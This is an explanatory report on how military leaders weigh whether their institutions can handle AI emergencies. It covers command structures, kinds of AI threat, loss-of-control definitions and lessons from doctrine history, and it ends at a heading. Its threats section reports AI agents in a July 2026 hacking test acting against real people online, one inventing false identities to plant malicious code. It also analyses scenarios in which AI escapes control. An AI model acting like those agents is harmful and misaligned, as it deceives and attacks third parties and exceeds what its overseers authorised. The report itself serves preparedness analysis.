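# How military leaders decide when they doubt that institutions can manage AI threats

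## The decision leaders face and who makes it

Military leaders often have to advise a government before anyone knows what has happened, and artificial intelligence (AI) has added to the possible causes. If a country's electricity, payment and telephone networks begin to fail together, the president or prime minister may ask a senior commander what to do. A hostile state may have attacked the networks, criminals may have attacked them for a ransom, or an AI system may be spreading through them with nobody directing it. Retaliation makes sense against a state and arrests make sense against a gang, but neither is much use against software that nobody is directing. The commander may have to answer within the hour, although attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack or incident, can take weeks.

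The commander's advice has to address how dangerous the threat is, what would work against it, and whether the country's own institutions can do what would work. People easily confuse these questions, but a confident answer to one does little to answer the others. Suppose engineers are sure that they could halt the failure by cutting a dozen data centres off from the internet. The commander then knows what would work, but may still doubt that anybody has the legal power to order private companies to disconnect, or that the order could reach them by the afternoon. This report is about that kind of doubt.

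Institutional adequacy is an institution's ability to detect, understand, decide on and act against a given threat in time and with lawful authority. Perceived adequacy is a leader's belief about that ability. The leader may be wrong in either direction, trusting a crisis committee that will fail to act or dismissing one that would have managed the threat.

Some of the doubt has a basis. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study from the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found gaps under all three questions. Experts did not agree on which AI capabilities could let a system escape human control, or on the best warning signs. Ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection might not contain such a system. Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency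 response. These are analysts' judgements about preparedness in mid-2025, not evidence of what serving commanders believe.

### Who decides in Washington

In the United States the commander would not make the decision. The chain of command for operations goes from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass orders along that chain. But the Chairman's main job is to give advice. The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024) section makes the Chairman the principal military adviser to the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary of Defense.

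The same law allows a service chief who thinks that the government cannot cope to tell the President. A member of the Joint Chiefs who disagrees with the Chairman may submit a separate opinion, which the Chairman must present alongside the official advice. Members may also advise the President on their own judgement after telling the Secretary and the Chairman. Combatant commanders have no equivalent right in this section, which only requires the Chairman to consult them "as necessary". The Chairman must also make sure that dissenting opinions do not unduly delay the main advice, which could easily conflict with the duty to present them in a crisis that lasts hours.

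Civilians make the decision, most of them appointed by an elected President. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025) describes the process. The National Security Council advises the President, who chairs it. The Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group under the National Security Advisor, develops options for the President. It can settle lesser matters itself, but only if every voting attendee backs the same option or formally abstains. Otherwise the issue goes to the Council. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the CIA attend both bodies as non-voting members. In the example of the failing networks, the people with the best information about the attacker and the military options would therefore have no vote, though they could speak.

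The National Security Advisor largely determines who else attends and may keep the list short for secrecy. The Council's statutory members include the director of pandemic preparedness, but the memorandum lists no equivalent official for AI, so technical knowledge of AI has to come from invited guests or an attendee's staff.

President Donald Trump has since added a body devoted entirely to AI. In October 2026 he put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026). The members named in the story are all civilians, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump told the force to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, a much wider brief than crisis response.

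Authority is clearer for the government's most sensitive networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) confirms the Director of the National Security Agency as "National Manager" for national security systems, the computer systems used for military, intelligence and classified work. But a country's payment and telephone networks are mostly outside that category.

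### NATO and the companies

An American commander may also have to work through NATO, which makes every decision by consensus, without voting. This applies from the North Atlantic Council down through its subordinate committees, and members consult until they reach a decision they can all accept. NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* page describes the Council as the alliance's "principal political decision-making body".

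NATO's consensus rule is more a habit than a law. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) points out that the 1949 treaty, with limited exceptions, does not say how the allies should make decisions. In 2003, after the allies had quarrelled over Iraq, some US senators proposed abolishing the rule, without success. NATO describes the process as generally rapid, because members talk constantly and know each other's positions in advance. That may be true for familiar problems, but it seems less likely for an event whose cause the allies cannot name, since they would have no settled positions to start from. Article 4 of the treaty does help. NATO's account of consultation explains that a member can use it to bring any security concern to the Council, so the allies can start talking before they have identified who or what caused the event.

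Neither Washington nor NATO holds most of the technical knowledge. Somani and colleagues found that AI developers do most of the pre-release testing and later monitoring needed to detect dangerous behaviour, with limited checking by outsiders. Much of the restraint is also voluntary. A week before announcing the task force, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord that would in effect let the industry police itself. A commander who wants to know whether an AI system is behind a network failure may therefore have to ask the firm that built it. The firm may not know, and it has its own interests in the answer.

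### Three kinds of AI threat

How much a commander needs the company depends on what sort of threat it is.

The most familiar AI threat is an adversary using AI. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic effect, and that the main constraint has been a shortage of experts. AI eases that shortage. A government with a few dozen first-rate hackers might mount a campaign that once needed hundreds. The enemy still has aims and something to lose, so deterrence and retaliation still apply.

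A military's own AI system can cause an accident without any enemy involvement. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) were taking a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, when some of them acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Staff contained them within about an hour of noticing, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm. One agent had invented false identities to get malicious code into a public software project. To the volunteer it targeted, the agent would have looked much like a human attacker. A state affected by another state's AI accident could likewise badly misjudge who or what was behind it.

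Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and that they cannot readily stop it. The July agents acted outside that direction but could readily be stopped. The only examples that meet both conditions are fictional. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), for instance, presented players in a simulated Principals Committee with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Leaders facing such a threat would have no government to warn or bargain with. The threat would also endanger every country "regardless of which nation develops it", as one speaker says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control.

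The phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous, partly because armed forces already use it for other things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found it applied in official US documents to an adversary seizing a nuclear weapon, to stolen information and to near-misses in air combat. Writers on AI also disagree about what it means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, would also count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The July test would count as loss of control under the bill's definition but not the report's. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term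 "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules.

The narrow meaning of "loss of control" has some merit. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that catastrophic cases need a different urgency and a different response, and Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will lead people to raise false alarms. But a strict definition is little help in the early hours, when nobody can tell whether control will be easy to recover. At that stage, a duty officer could at least find out whether the responsible people can readily stop the system, which is another way to define the term.

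None of the three kinds of threat requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the definition, and some tie loss of control to systems well beyond human ability, while others say it requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Security officials do take AGI seriously in their planning. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Its main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including AGI or something far beyond it within five years. The paper also lists slower dangers, such as military decline in countries that adopt AI too late, which a commander would not face as a sudden emergency.

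### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents are now very good at long technical tasks with a checkable answer, and less good at work that calls for judgement. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its original chart, from March 2025, showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and the more recent pace has been closer to every four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds harder and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

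AI agents' performance inside companies is also less consistent than the charts suggest. OpenAI disclosed in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours (Fortune, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times those Google sees.

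A commander should take only limited comfort from this, because breaking into a computer is exactly the sort of task where success is easy to check. In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

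Full loss of control is a further step, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at the level required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated this judgement in August but cited the February report for it, so there is only one assessment, and it predates the institute's findings on the two later models.

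### What "existential" means

An existential threat is a threat to the survival of a state or of humanity. Most AI incidents so far have fallen far short of that. Stix and colleagues offer a scale with approximate boundaries. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but stay under the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The July test was at most a deviation.

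A military leader's scale would differ slightly, because on this scale a disaster that destroyed one state but spared the rest of humanity would count only as "bounded". The worst cases also might not look serious at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. If that is right, the first report of an existential threat could be hard to tell from the report of a minor one.

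## When a threat does not fit military doctrine

Doctrine is the set of agreed principles a military uses to recognise kinds of threat and choose how to respond. It helps commanders act quickly by settling most questions beforehand. In the summer of 1940, Keith Park, who commanded the British fighters guarding the approaches to London, often had minutes to decide how many squadrons to send against a German raid, and a bad guess could mean losing an airfield. But he already knew that the bombers were hostile, that fighters were the right response and that he had the authority to send them. Commanders whose country's networks are failing for unknown reasons have to work out during the crisis whether they are under attack, how to respond and whether they have the authority to do so.

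Doctrine also unites a military. *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine* (Fay, 2016) summarises the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that armed forces adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty. They spend most of their existence waiting for a war that they can seldom rehearse realistically. Doctrine gives their leaders a common way of thinking about that war, and shows allies, enemies and the civilians who fund them what the force is for. These functions make doctrine hard to change. Officers have also trained in the old doctrine, bought equipment for it and won promotion by mastering it, and they can reasonably fear that a half-finished replacement would serve them worse than a flawed doctrine that everybody knows.

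### Who gets doctrine to change

Posen studied Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that militaries rarely change doctrine on their own. Civilian leaders make them change, usually after a defeat or when a threat is growing. Because civilians lack the expertise to write doctrine, they work through a "maverick", an officer who agrees that change is necessary. Stephen Rosen, another political scientist, thought senior officers mattered more. According to Revels and Uribe's *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), he found that major change happens when senior officers rethink how their service will fight and open paths to promotion for younger officers who adopt the new way of fighting.

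Rosen's best-known example is the aircraft carrier. U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) recounts how aviators objected when the US Navy chose William Moffett, a battleship sailor, as the first head of its Bureau of Aeronautics. Moffett proved the right choice because he could explain what carriers were for and win the power struggle within the officer corps. Even so, the Navy first formally considered aviation in 1919 and didn't publish a carrier doctrine until 1943, 24 years later. If a doctrine for AI agents took as long, one begun this year would be ready in 2050.

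Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation* (Miller, 2005) found that outside pressures explain much of the change in US Army doctrine through the first half of the Cold War, which supports Posen's account. Towards the end of the Cold War, however, the Army failed to respond as its responsibilities widened. The 1990s fit Posen's account even less well. General Colin Powell, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed cutting the armed forces by a quarter without changing their structure or doctrine. According to Fay, military leaders disliked the cut but accepted it to avoid more fundamental changes, and then united to hold off civilian reformers for more than a decade. Civilian pressure seems to work best when the services disagree.

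War can speed up changes in equipment without speeding up changes in doctrine. Revels and Uribe point out that forces in current conflicts may adapt in cycles as short as 30 days, but that Ukraine has not made its drone improvements standard doctrine across its army.

American civilians have started to push the military on AI. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would have made the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The annual defence act then ordered a similar body of senior leaders to be set up by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, at the Institute for Law & AI, describe its task as forming policy on how to evaluate, govern and reduce the risks of advanced AI, including AGI. This looks like Posen's pattern, except that no defeat has given the civilians extra leverage. Rosen's account suggests asking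 instead whether a colonel can become a general by specialising in AI systems that escape control. The US Army has commissioned technology executives directly into its reserves through a unit called Detachment 201, which brings in knowledge but does not by itself create such a career for regular officers.

### What a threat assessment takes for granted

An officer assessing a threat normally assumes that someone is behind it, that their intentions are at least partly readable, and that they value things they could lose. The officer also assumes that their preparations leave signs and that a known countermeasure exists. These assumptions fit a hostile state massing tanks on a border, but they fit the three kinds of AI threat unevenly.

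| Assumption | Adversary using AI | A military's own AI accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable actor | Holds, though attribution may take weeks | Holds for the owner, may fail for other states | Fails: a developer may exist, but nobody is directing the system |
| Readable intentions | Mostly holds | Misleads: an accident can look deliberate | Doubtful |
| Something to lose | Holds | Holds for the owner, who intended no attack | Fails for the system, holds for its developer |
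| Warning signs | Weaker than before | Partly holds, through testing and monitoring | Doubtful: experts disagree on the signs |
| A known countermeasure | Mostly holds | Usually holds: the owner stops the system | Uncertain |

Most of the old framework still applies when an adversary uses AI, but early warning is harder to get. Foreign intelligence services could notice a government recruiting and training a large force of hackers. With AI, a government needs far fewer hackers, so there is less for those services to notice.

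An accident with a military's own AI is more awkward, because the assumptions can hold for its owner but not for a foreign government. The owner can read the system's records, check what its operators told it to do and switch it off. The foreign government sees only an attack coming from a military network. If it applies its usual method, which will appear to fit, it will identify an actor, infer a hostile intention that did not exist and perhaps threaten to retaliate.

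Loss of control fits military doctrine least well. An AI system may pursue a result so persistently that people speak of its goals, but spies cannot discover those goals by intercepting a cabinet's messages, and any explanation the system gives for its actions may be unreliable. There is also no obvious punishment to threaten it with. Governments could still deter developers, who may fear prosecution, and states, which may fear blame for what their companies release. That might make loss of control less likely, but it would not help much once a system was already spreading.

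### The atomic bomb and the purpose of armed forces

American strategists also had to rethink a great deal in 1945. Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor working on naval theory when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he had put sea power aside and begun a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon*.

In the book's most famous essay, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) began with how quickly atomic bombs could destroy a city. Conventional bombers needed a long campaign, which gave the defender a chance to respond. Atomic bombs might do it in a day, and Brodie saw no good reason to expect a specific defence against them. Many intelligent people concluded that military policy had become pointless, but Brodie argued that they had overlooked retaliation. Even a guaranteed victory would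 not be worth having for an attacker that expected to lose its own cities. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, as would the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. The military had until then existed mainly to fight and win wars, but Brodie wrote that from now on "its chief purpose must be to avert" them.

Brodie turned this into instructions. American officers still imagined a small peacetime force that would expand after war broke out, as it had in the 1940s. Brodie called this "pre-atomic thinking", since a country that had lost its cities would have no industry to support the expansion. It would have to fight with the troops already mobilised and the weapons already in store. He argued that the force assigned to retaliate should be based away from the cities and have its own communications. Its commander should be free to act once certain that the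 country was under atomic attack, since the supreme command might be dead or out of contact. Brodie's plan settled in advance who could act if the government stopped working, and on what evidence.

Brodie doubted that the military would adapt. He complained in the essay that the admirals who spent years denying that aircraft threatened battleships had never even fitted enough anti-aircraft guns to make their claim true. As Posen might expect, the new idea came from a civilian, but Brodie was a professor with no power to impose it. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that some of his predictions were wrong but judges that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better.

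The essay is an incomplete model for AI, though, because Brodie changed the purpose of the military but kept nearly all the assumptions of threat assessment. Brodie called the objection that a victim might not know who had sent the bombs "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", since there were only two or three great powers and open hostility was sure to come before any attack. Deterrence as Brodie described it requires certainty about who attacked and an enemy with cities to lose, and a rogue AI system would meet neither condition. Brodie worried enough about secret bomb-building to demand almost perfect safeguards in any scheme of international control, but even that was something a government would do for reasons other governments could understand.

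Brodie also rejected preventive war, meaning war started to remove a danger before it is imminent, as a response to doubt about institutions. In a 1959 book quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), Brodie wrote that it was "somewhat bizarre" to choose something so drastic and terrible mostly on the grounds that "we or our heirs" would be too stupid to handle the problem later.

### The 1995 exercises on information warfare

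As computer networks spread, defenders could no longer be certain who was attacking them. In 1995 the US Secretary of Defense set up a board on information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran to support the board. The players were senior members of the national security community and representatives of telecommunications and information systems companies. The scenario was a fictional war around the year 2000 between Iran and the United States and its allies, centred on a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June, revising it as it went. It called the series "The Day After", a name it had already used for exercises on nuclear proliferation.

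The players soon stopped treating the war as confined to the Gulf. Targets inside the United States might be just as exposed as the headquarters in the region, so there was no front line. The players also had no adequate way to tell an attack on a network from espionage, an accident or a thrill-seeking hacker, so they were unsure who was attacking, or whether anyone was. This uncertainty also blurred the line between crime and war, and the players disagreed about whether to mix domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence.

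They did broadly agree that drastic steps such as shutting down infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that a shutdown would even be possible in a crisis. That should worry a commander who hopes to stop an AI system by disconnecting data centres. But while shutting down a power grid to protect it causes the outage that an attacker wants, disconnecting the computers that an AI system runs on might stop the system.

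The players in RAND's exercises did not agree on how serious the threat was. But Molander and colleagues noticed that players almost always saw it as more serious as the exercise went on. The same had happened to the researchers, who found more hard problems without concrete solutions the longer they worked on it. This might be because the threat really was serious, or because spending a day in an alarming scenario alarms people. The exercises could not distinguish between these explanations.

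Brodie could state a new military purpose in one sentence because everyone knew what the bomb did and roughly who might have it. RAND, by contrast, first recommended putting somebody in charge, in the Executive Office of the President. Its second recommendation was to find out how vulnerable the country was. It warned that a president who asked whether the country was under attack should not have to accept "a foot-shuffling 'we don't know'". It also proposed a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country running under attack.

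Three decades later, it is clear who is in charge of the government's most sensitive systems, but much less clear who is in charge of payment and telephone networks.

### The argument that AGI breaks the framework

Some military writers believe that advanced AI will require a much bigger change than either of these. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, the theorist Zweibelson (2026) argues that no existing military framework can contain or manage AGI. Zweibelson starts by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. A bomb does what its makers designed it to do, so people would be to blame for a nuclear war. AGI could change its own purpose, and its operators might not notice.

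Zweibelson traces Western doctrine to thinkers such as Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who treated war as a continuation of politics. In this doctrine, states use armies to break an opponent's will, and the result is visible on the battlefield. AGI would have no reason to fight that way. It could attack a society's shared sense of reality with untraceable cyberattacks, market collapses and large amounts of convincing fake material, until people could no longer tell what was happening to them. Zweibelson calls this "phantasmal war". In one fictional scenario, some 80% of Taiwanese people abruptly stop resisting rule by China. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the holdouts make little use of computers or certain social media.

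Zweibelson proposes "techno-eschatology" as a replacement. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport used "eschatological" for theories in which history leads to a final battle, after which there is no more war. Zweibelson applies this idea to technology, arguing that AGI might end war by ending humanity's ability to wage it, and that leaders would get only one chance to choose the right strategy, probably between 2027 and 2030. Some governments might think a nuclear first strike justified, since a rival would be vulnerable only in the short period before it achieved AGI.

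The contrast with nuclear weapons explains well why deterrence carries over so badly to loss of control, but other parts of the argument are weaker. Zweibelson defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant domain, which most writers would call superintelligence. Much of the argument therefore does not apply to a system that only matches human ability. The idea of phantasmal war is also very hard to use in planning. If the victims cannot detect such a war, commanders can infer little from calm or chaos about whether one is under way. A commander who took the idea literally could use it to justify almost any action or inaction.

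James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that AGI systems will fight the opening battles of future wars far too fast for people to intervene. He would still direct these systems through an existing military concept, "commander's intent", which tells subordinates what a commander wants to achieve so that they can act without further orders. For an AGI system, the intent might run to tens of thousands of pages, including the moral limits that human officers would have understood without being told. Lacey would also leave the decision to start a war to people, because of the history of false nuclear alerts. His proposal assumes that the system obeys, and he says little about what to do when it stops following the intent.

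### The case for the doctrine that already exists

A sceptic could answer that people already have procedures for most of an AI emergency. Cyber defenders start isolating infected machines and restoring systems from clean copies before they know who the intruder is. Emergency managers get hospitals running on generators regardless of what cut the power. Counter-proliferation, which aims to stop dangerous weapons and their ingredients from spreading, includes tracking scarce materials, and the most advanced chips are scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute didn't need a new theory of war to quickly contain the agents in its July 2026 test.

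Zweibelson's recommendations support the sceptic to some extent. They include sanctions, export controls on chips and better protection of companies' secrets. Zweibelson also notes that building AGI still seems to require large server farms, a lot of power and specialised engineers, which inspectors might be able to detect. These are conventional tools, so recommending them contradicts the claim that conventional frameworks fail, unless the failure begins only after somebody has built AGI.

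The sceptic can also object to AGI as a category for planning. Its definition is still in dispute, so no duty officer could tell when AGI had arrived, and a government could hardly tell that a rival was about to reach it. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a digest of opposing views, includes the complaint that chasing AGI is a dangerous distraction. Congress may have seen some of the difficulty with the term. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* drops "general intelligence" from the committee's name in Rounds's bill and refers to "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities", although AGI is still part of the committee's work.

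Past forecasts are another reason for caution, but they also weaken the sceptic's case. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed AI for the Pentagon in January 2017. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, it advised that spending on AGI "should be modest" because the area was not advancing rapidly. As the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported, it distinguished two meanings of autonomy, which were choosing one's own goals and only following complicated rules. JASON thought that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards choosing goals. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported general agreement among experts that general AI was many decades away.

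Less than eight years later, Congress was legislating for AGI. JASON's two kinds of autonomy have also become harder to separate. The agents in July's test were pursuing a task people had given them, but nobody had told them to act against strangers on the open internet, and no rule spelled out the false identities one of them invented. A less famous warning from JASON has held up better. It said that neural networks were so intricate that engineers had little sense of how they would fail, and that the Pentagon might not be able to check their reliability with existing methods.

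JASON and Zweibelson both made planning depend on when AGI would arrive, with opposite results. A commander could avoid the forecast by asking questions that can be answered during an incident, such as whether anybody is directing the system, whether its owner can stop it and what it can reach. Existing doctrine can help in many cases, but it has least to offer when nobody is directing the system and its owner cannot stop it. Restoring clean copies does little good if the system gets back into them, and export controls come too late for chips it is already using. Emergency plans might keep hospitals open while engineers look for a way to shut the system down, but they do not cover what a commander should do if the engineers fail.

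## What makes an institution adequate, and what security professionals believe

If the engineers cannot shut an AI system down, the commander depends on the rest of the government. Officials have to notice that the shutdown has failed, choose a more drastic step, and have the power to carry it out. A general impression that Washington is slow, or that it usually copes in the end, is little help in predicting which of these will go wrong.

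### Five tests

Institutional adequacy is easier to judge in five parts. Detection means learning of the threat early enough to act on it. When a country's networks begin to fail, the power company, the banks and the telephone operators each see their own outage, and the government detects the wider threat only if somebody puts the reports together. Understanding means working out what sort of event it is and what is still unknown. Timely decision means making a choice while it still matters. Means and authority are the tools to carry out the decision and the legal right to use them. Coordination means that separate organisations act together and don't undo each other's work.

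A government generally has to pass all five, because failing one can make passing the other four useless. For example, a correct diagnosis at noon does not help if the cabinet does not meet until six. Whether a government passes also depends on the threat. A committee that handles ransomware well over three days may fail against AI agents that spread in three hours, even if its members are just as competent.

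People often treat technical capability, public trust or legitimacy as a substitute for adequacy. The National Security Agency has some of the world's best hackers, but most payment and telephone networks lie outside the systems its director oversees. Citizens may trust an unready agency or despise a very good one. Legitimacy, meaning that people accept an institution's right to decide, comes closer, since adequacy includes lawful authority. But a lawful order can still meet resistance. If the owners of a data centre think the president is disconnecting them for political reasons, they may consult lawyers before asking their engineers to carry out the order. Trust and legitimacy matter to a commander in a crisis mostly because they affect how fast other people comply.

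### Why competent organisations fail

Eliot Cohen, an American political scientist, and John Gooch, a British historian, studied military disasters in *Military Misfortunes* (1990). They were wary of blaming one general and looked for failures of organisation instead. An armed force can fail to learn from available experience, to anticipate a danger it could reasonably have foreseen, or to adapt when events surprise it.

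The US Navy failed to learn in 1942, when German submarines sank hundreds of ships off the American coast. The British had been fighting the same submarines for more than two years and had told the Americans what worked. The Navy readily adopted British devices and tactics, but it was much slower to copy how the British organised the work, which kept the people tracking submarines in close touch with the people directing escorts and aircraft. It did not create a single headquarters for the job until May 1943, when it set up the Tenth Fleet, which had no ships of its own. The Navy had the means and a good deal of information but failed to coordinate them.

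The institutions in Cohen and Gooch's other cases failed in different ways. In 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian troops gathering but misunderstood the threat, because its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft. At Suvla Bay in 1915 British troops landed against very few Ottoman defenders and had the means to advance, but nobody made the decision in time, and the troops stayed near the beach while Ottoman reinforcements arrived to stop them. France in 1940 suffered all three kinds of failure at once.

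When a threat is new, institutions have less experience to learn from and less basis for anticipating events, so more depends on how well they adapt. Outsiders can sometimes observe whether an institution adapts. A commander, for example, can ask what it changed after its last bad surprise.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, which he called interactive complexity, and faults spread before anyone can step in, which he called tight coupling. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. AI agents working at high speed across many companies' networks seem to fit his description.

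Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had meanwhile been studying organisations that had very few accidents where many would be expected, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credited constant training, backup people and equipment, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior staff act. On the carriers they studied, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could halt flying. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

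Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near-misses, some of them caused by safety measures, in a case that had seemed to favor the optimists because the weapons program had money, discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have silenced the radar and the bomber together, which is what commanders expected to see in a Soviet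 attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also found that the military learned less from near-misses than the optimists would expect, partly because people who reported them risked blame. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations did well and had never promised that good organisation would prevent every accident. The record can't quite settle this, because decades without an accidental nuclear explosion could be due to good safety, good luck or both. But Thule does show the importance of checking whether a backup can fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. For example, two government committees are not much better than one if both get their facts from the same AI company.

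Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, gives "adequacy" another meaning in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls a system adequate at a task if outsiders cannot find large, cheap improvements that it has missed. In one of his examples, ordinary light boxes had not helped his partner's winter depression, so he hung more than a hundred bright bulbs around their home. This seemed to work, and he could find no study that had tried anything similar. He mostly blames incentives for such gaps. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well, the people with the knowledge may be unable to convince them, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can change alone.

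This is a different standard from the five tests. A government could miss many easy improvements and still contain a particular AI system, or do everything anyone could think of and still fail. But Yudkowsky's account of incentives applies well to an AI emergency. An official who disconnects a data centre over a false alarm will be blamed personally, while a whole committee will share the blame for waiting too long. The company knows the most about the system, but officials have reason to discount what it tells them.

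A clever person can produce this kind of analysis about any institution they dislike. Yudkowsky recognises this danger and recommends testing such judgements against results. He also thinks that an individual usually can't beat a system even when it works badly. A commander may be right that the crisis committee will fail and still have no reason to think that acting alone would go better.

### When belief and reality differ

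Perceived adequacy can match the real thing or miss it, which gives four combinations.

| | The institution is adequate | The institution is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader believes it is adequate** | Justified trust: the leader works through it | Misplaced trust: the leader waits for action that will not come and prepares no alternative |
| **The leader believes it is inadequate** | Misplaced doubt: the leader bypasses or pre-empts people who would have managed | Justified doubt: the leader prepares alternatives, which may be no better |

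Leaders can keep trusting an inadequate institution until very late in a crisis. On 16 May 1940, six days into the German attack, Winston Churchill flew to Paris and asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin replied that there was none. British plans had relied on the French army, and little time was left to make new ones.

Misplaced doubt is harder to find in the records, because when a leader bypasses a sound institution, no one sees that it would have worked. The Cuban missile crisis is a near example. In October 1962 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, told President John F. Kennedy that blockading Cuba was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. The Joint Chiefs favoured air strikes and an invasion. The blockade and a private bargain got the missiles out, and Americans learned much later that Soviet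 troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. LeMay objected to the policy as much as to the institution, but he clearly did not expect Kennedy's process to produce a good result. His error, if it was one, did no harm because he argued his case and did not act on it alone.

Too much trust is easier for a leader to correct than too much doubt. A leader who trusts an institution too much can still prepare a second plan with modest effort, but one who doubts it too much may make the doubt come true. If generals stop bringing their best information to a committee because they expect it to dither, the committee will have less to go on and will probably dither. Which error people make is a matter of psychology, but they are more likely to misjudge an institution with no record, and the United States has recently created two of these.

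### The Pentagon's steering committee

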